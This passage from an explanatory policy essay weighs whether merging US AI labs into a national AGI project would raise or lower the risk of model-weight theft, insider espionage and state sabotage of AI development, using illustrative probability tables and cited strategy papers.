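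Public access is the hardest problem for the companies. Thiergart leaves open whether a lab could keep selling access to its models at SL5. If it could not, its best model would earn nothing from the public, and someone else would have to pay for it. Government could pay by owning the project or by buying secret work from several companies, as it bought the F-117 from Lockheed. The companies could still sell weaker models, but they would have to keep that work strictly separate from the secret work.

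### The risk of moving everything at once

The labs would have to hand over their weights, code, chips and staff before a merged project could protect them. For some months there would be extra copies of the weights, unfamiliar colleagues, temporary passwords and buildings still under construction. Guards would find it harder to tell theft from authorized transfers.

The labs might also bring spies with them. If each of three labs had a 30 per cent chance of already employing a spy, the merged project would start with a 66 per cent chance of having at least one, unless vetting found them first. A spy from the weakest lab might then get access to the leading lab's work. The Manhattan Project took a similar risk when it accepted Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, on Britain's word.

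An example shows how long the move could take to pay off. Suppose the separate labs have a combined 2 per cent risk of theft each month. A merger doubles this for six months, then cuts it to 1 per cent:

| Time from the start of the move | Risk without a merger | Risk with a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22% | 26% |
| 24 months | 38% | 35% |

On these invented numbers, merging reduces the risk of theft only after about 18 months. If AGI were a year away, it would make theft more likely during the year that mattered most. A theft early in that year might do less harm because the models would be weaker, but Hadshar doubts that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous.

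A careful government could reduce the risk by securing the labs where they are, building the new site while the labs keep working, moving only new projects into it, and vetting people before combining their access. Each of these steps would make the companies safer even if the merger never happened, which is a good reason to take them first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether to centralize, warns that a project without enough security could do more harm to national security than leaving things as they are.

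### Would a national project invite sabotage?

A rival that can't steal AGI might try to stop the United States from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to do this. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating AI. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

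Hadshar and Davidson similarly worry that centralizing might lead China to speed up its own work, try harder to steal the weights, or slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a national project have a division to prepare for stolen weights, threats of military action, and a rival reaching AGI first.

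One reply is that a rival would react to what American AI can do, whoever owns it. Thiergart expects the motive for sabotage to grow steeply once AI does much of the research that improves AI, especially if the two countries are close in AI capability. At that point, even a short interruption might make the victim lose the race permanently. A private lab with a large lead would then be as tempting a target as a national project, and its data centres would be just as easy to see from space.

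Government ownership might also deter an attack, because damaging a federal facility would more clearly be an act against the United States than damaging a company's building. That deterrent would do little to discourage covert sabotage, though, since the victim might mistake it for an accident or a bug. The US government could also promise to treat an attack on a private lab as an attack on the country.

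Having several projects more clearly helps against sabotage than against theft, because a thief needs to rob only one company, while a saboteur who wants to stop American AGI has to disable all of them. If each of three companies has an independent 20 per cent chance of being crippled, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single project with the same defences. The difference would be smaller if an enemy tampered with chips that all the companies used, or if the surviving companies were far behind the leader. A national project could get some of the same protection from spare sites and independent teams, but it would then have to defend more places against theft.

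How much merging the labs would add to the danger of espionage depends on what China's leaders already believe about AGI. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that they had not yet grasped its importance. If he was right, announcing a national project could have brought on the heaviest attacks sooner. But by October 2026, the American president had created a Super Intelligence Force, and its chairman had told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". China's leaders could tell from this, even without a merger, that American officials consider AGI development a race.
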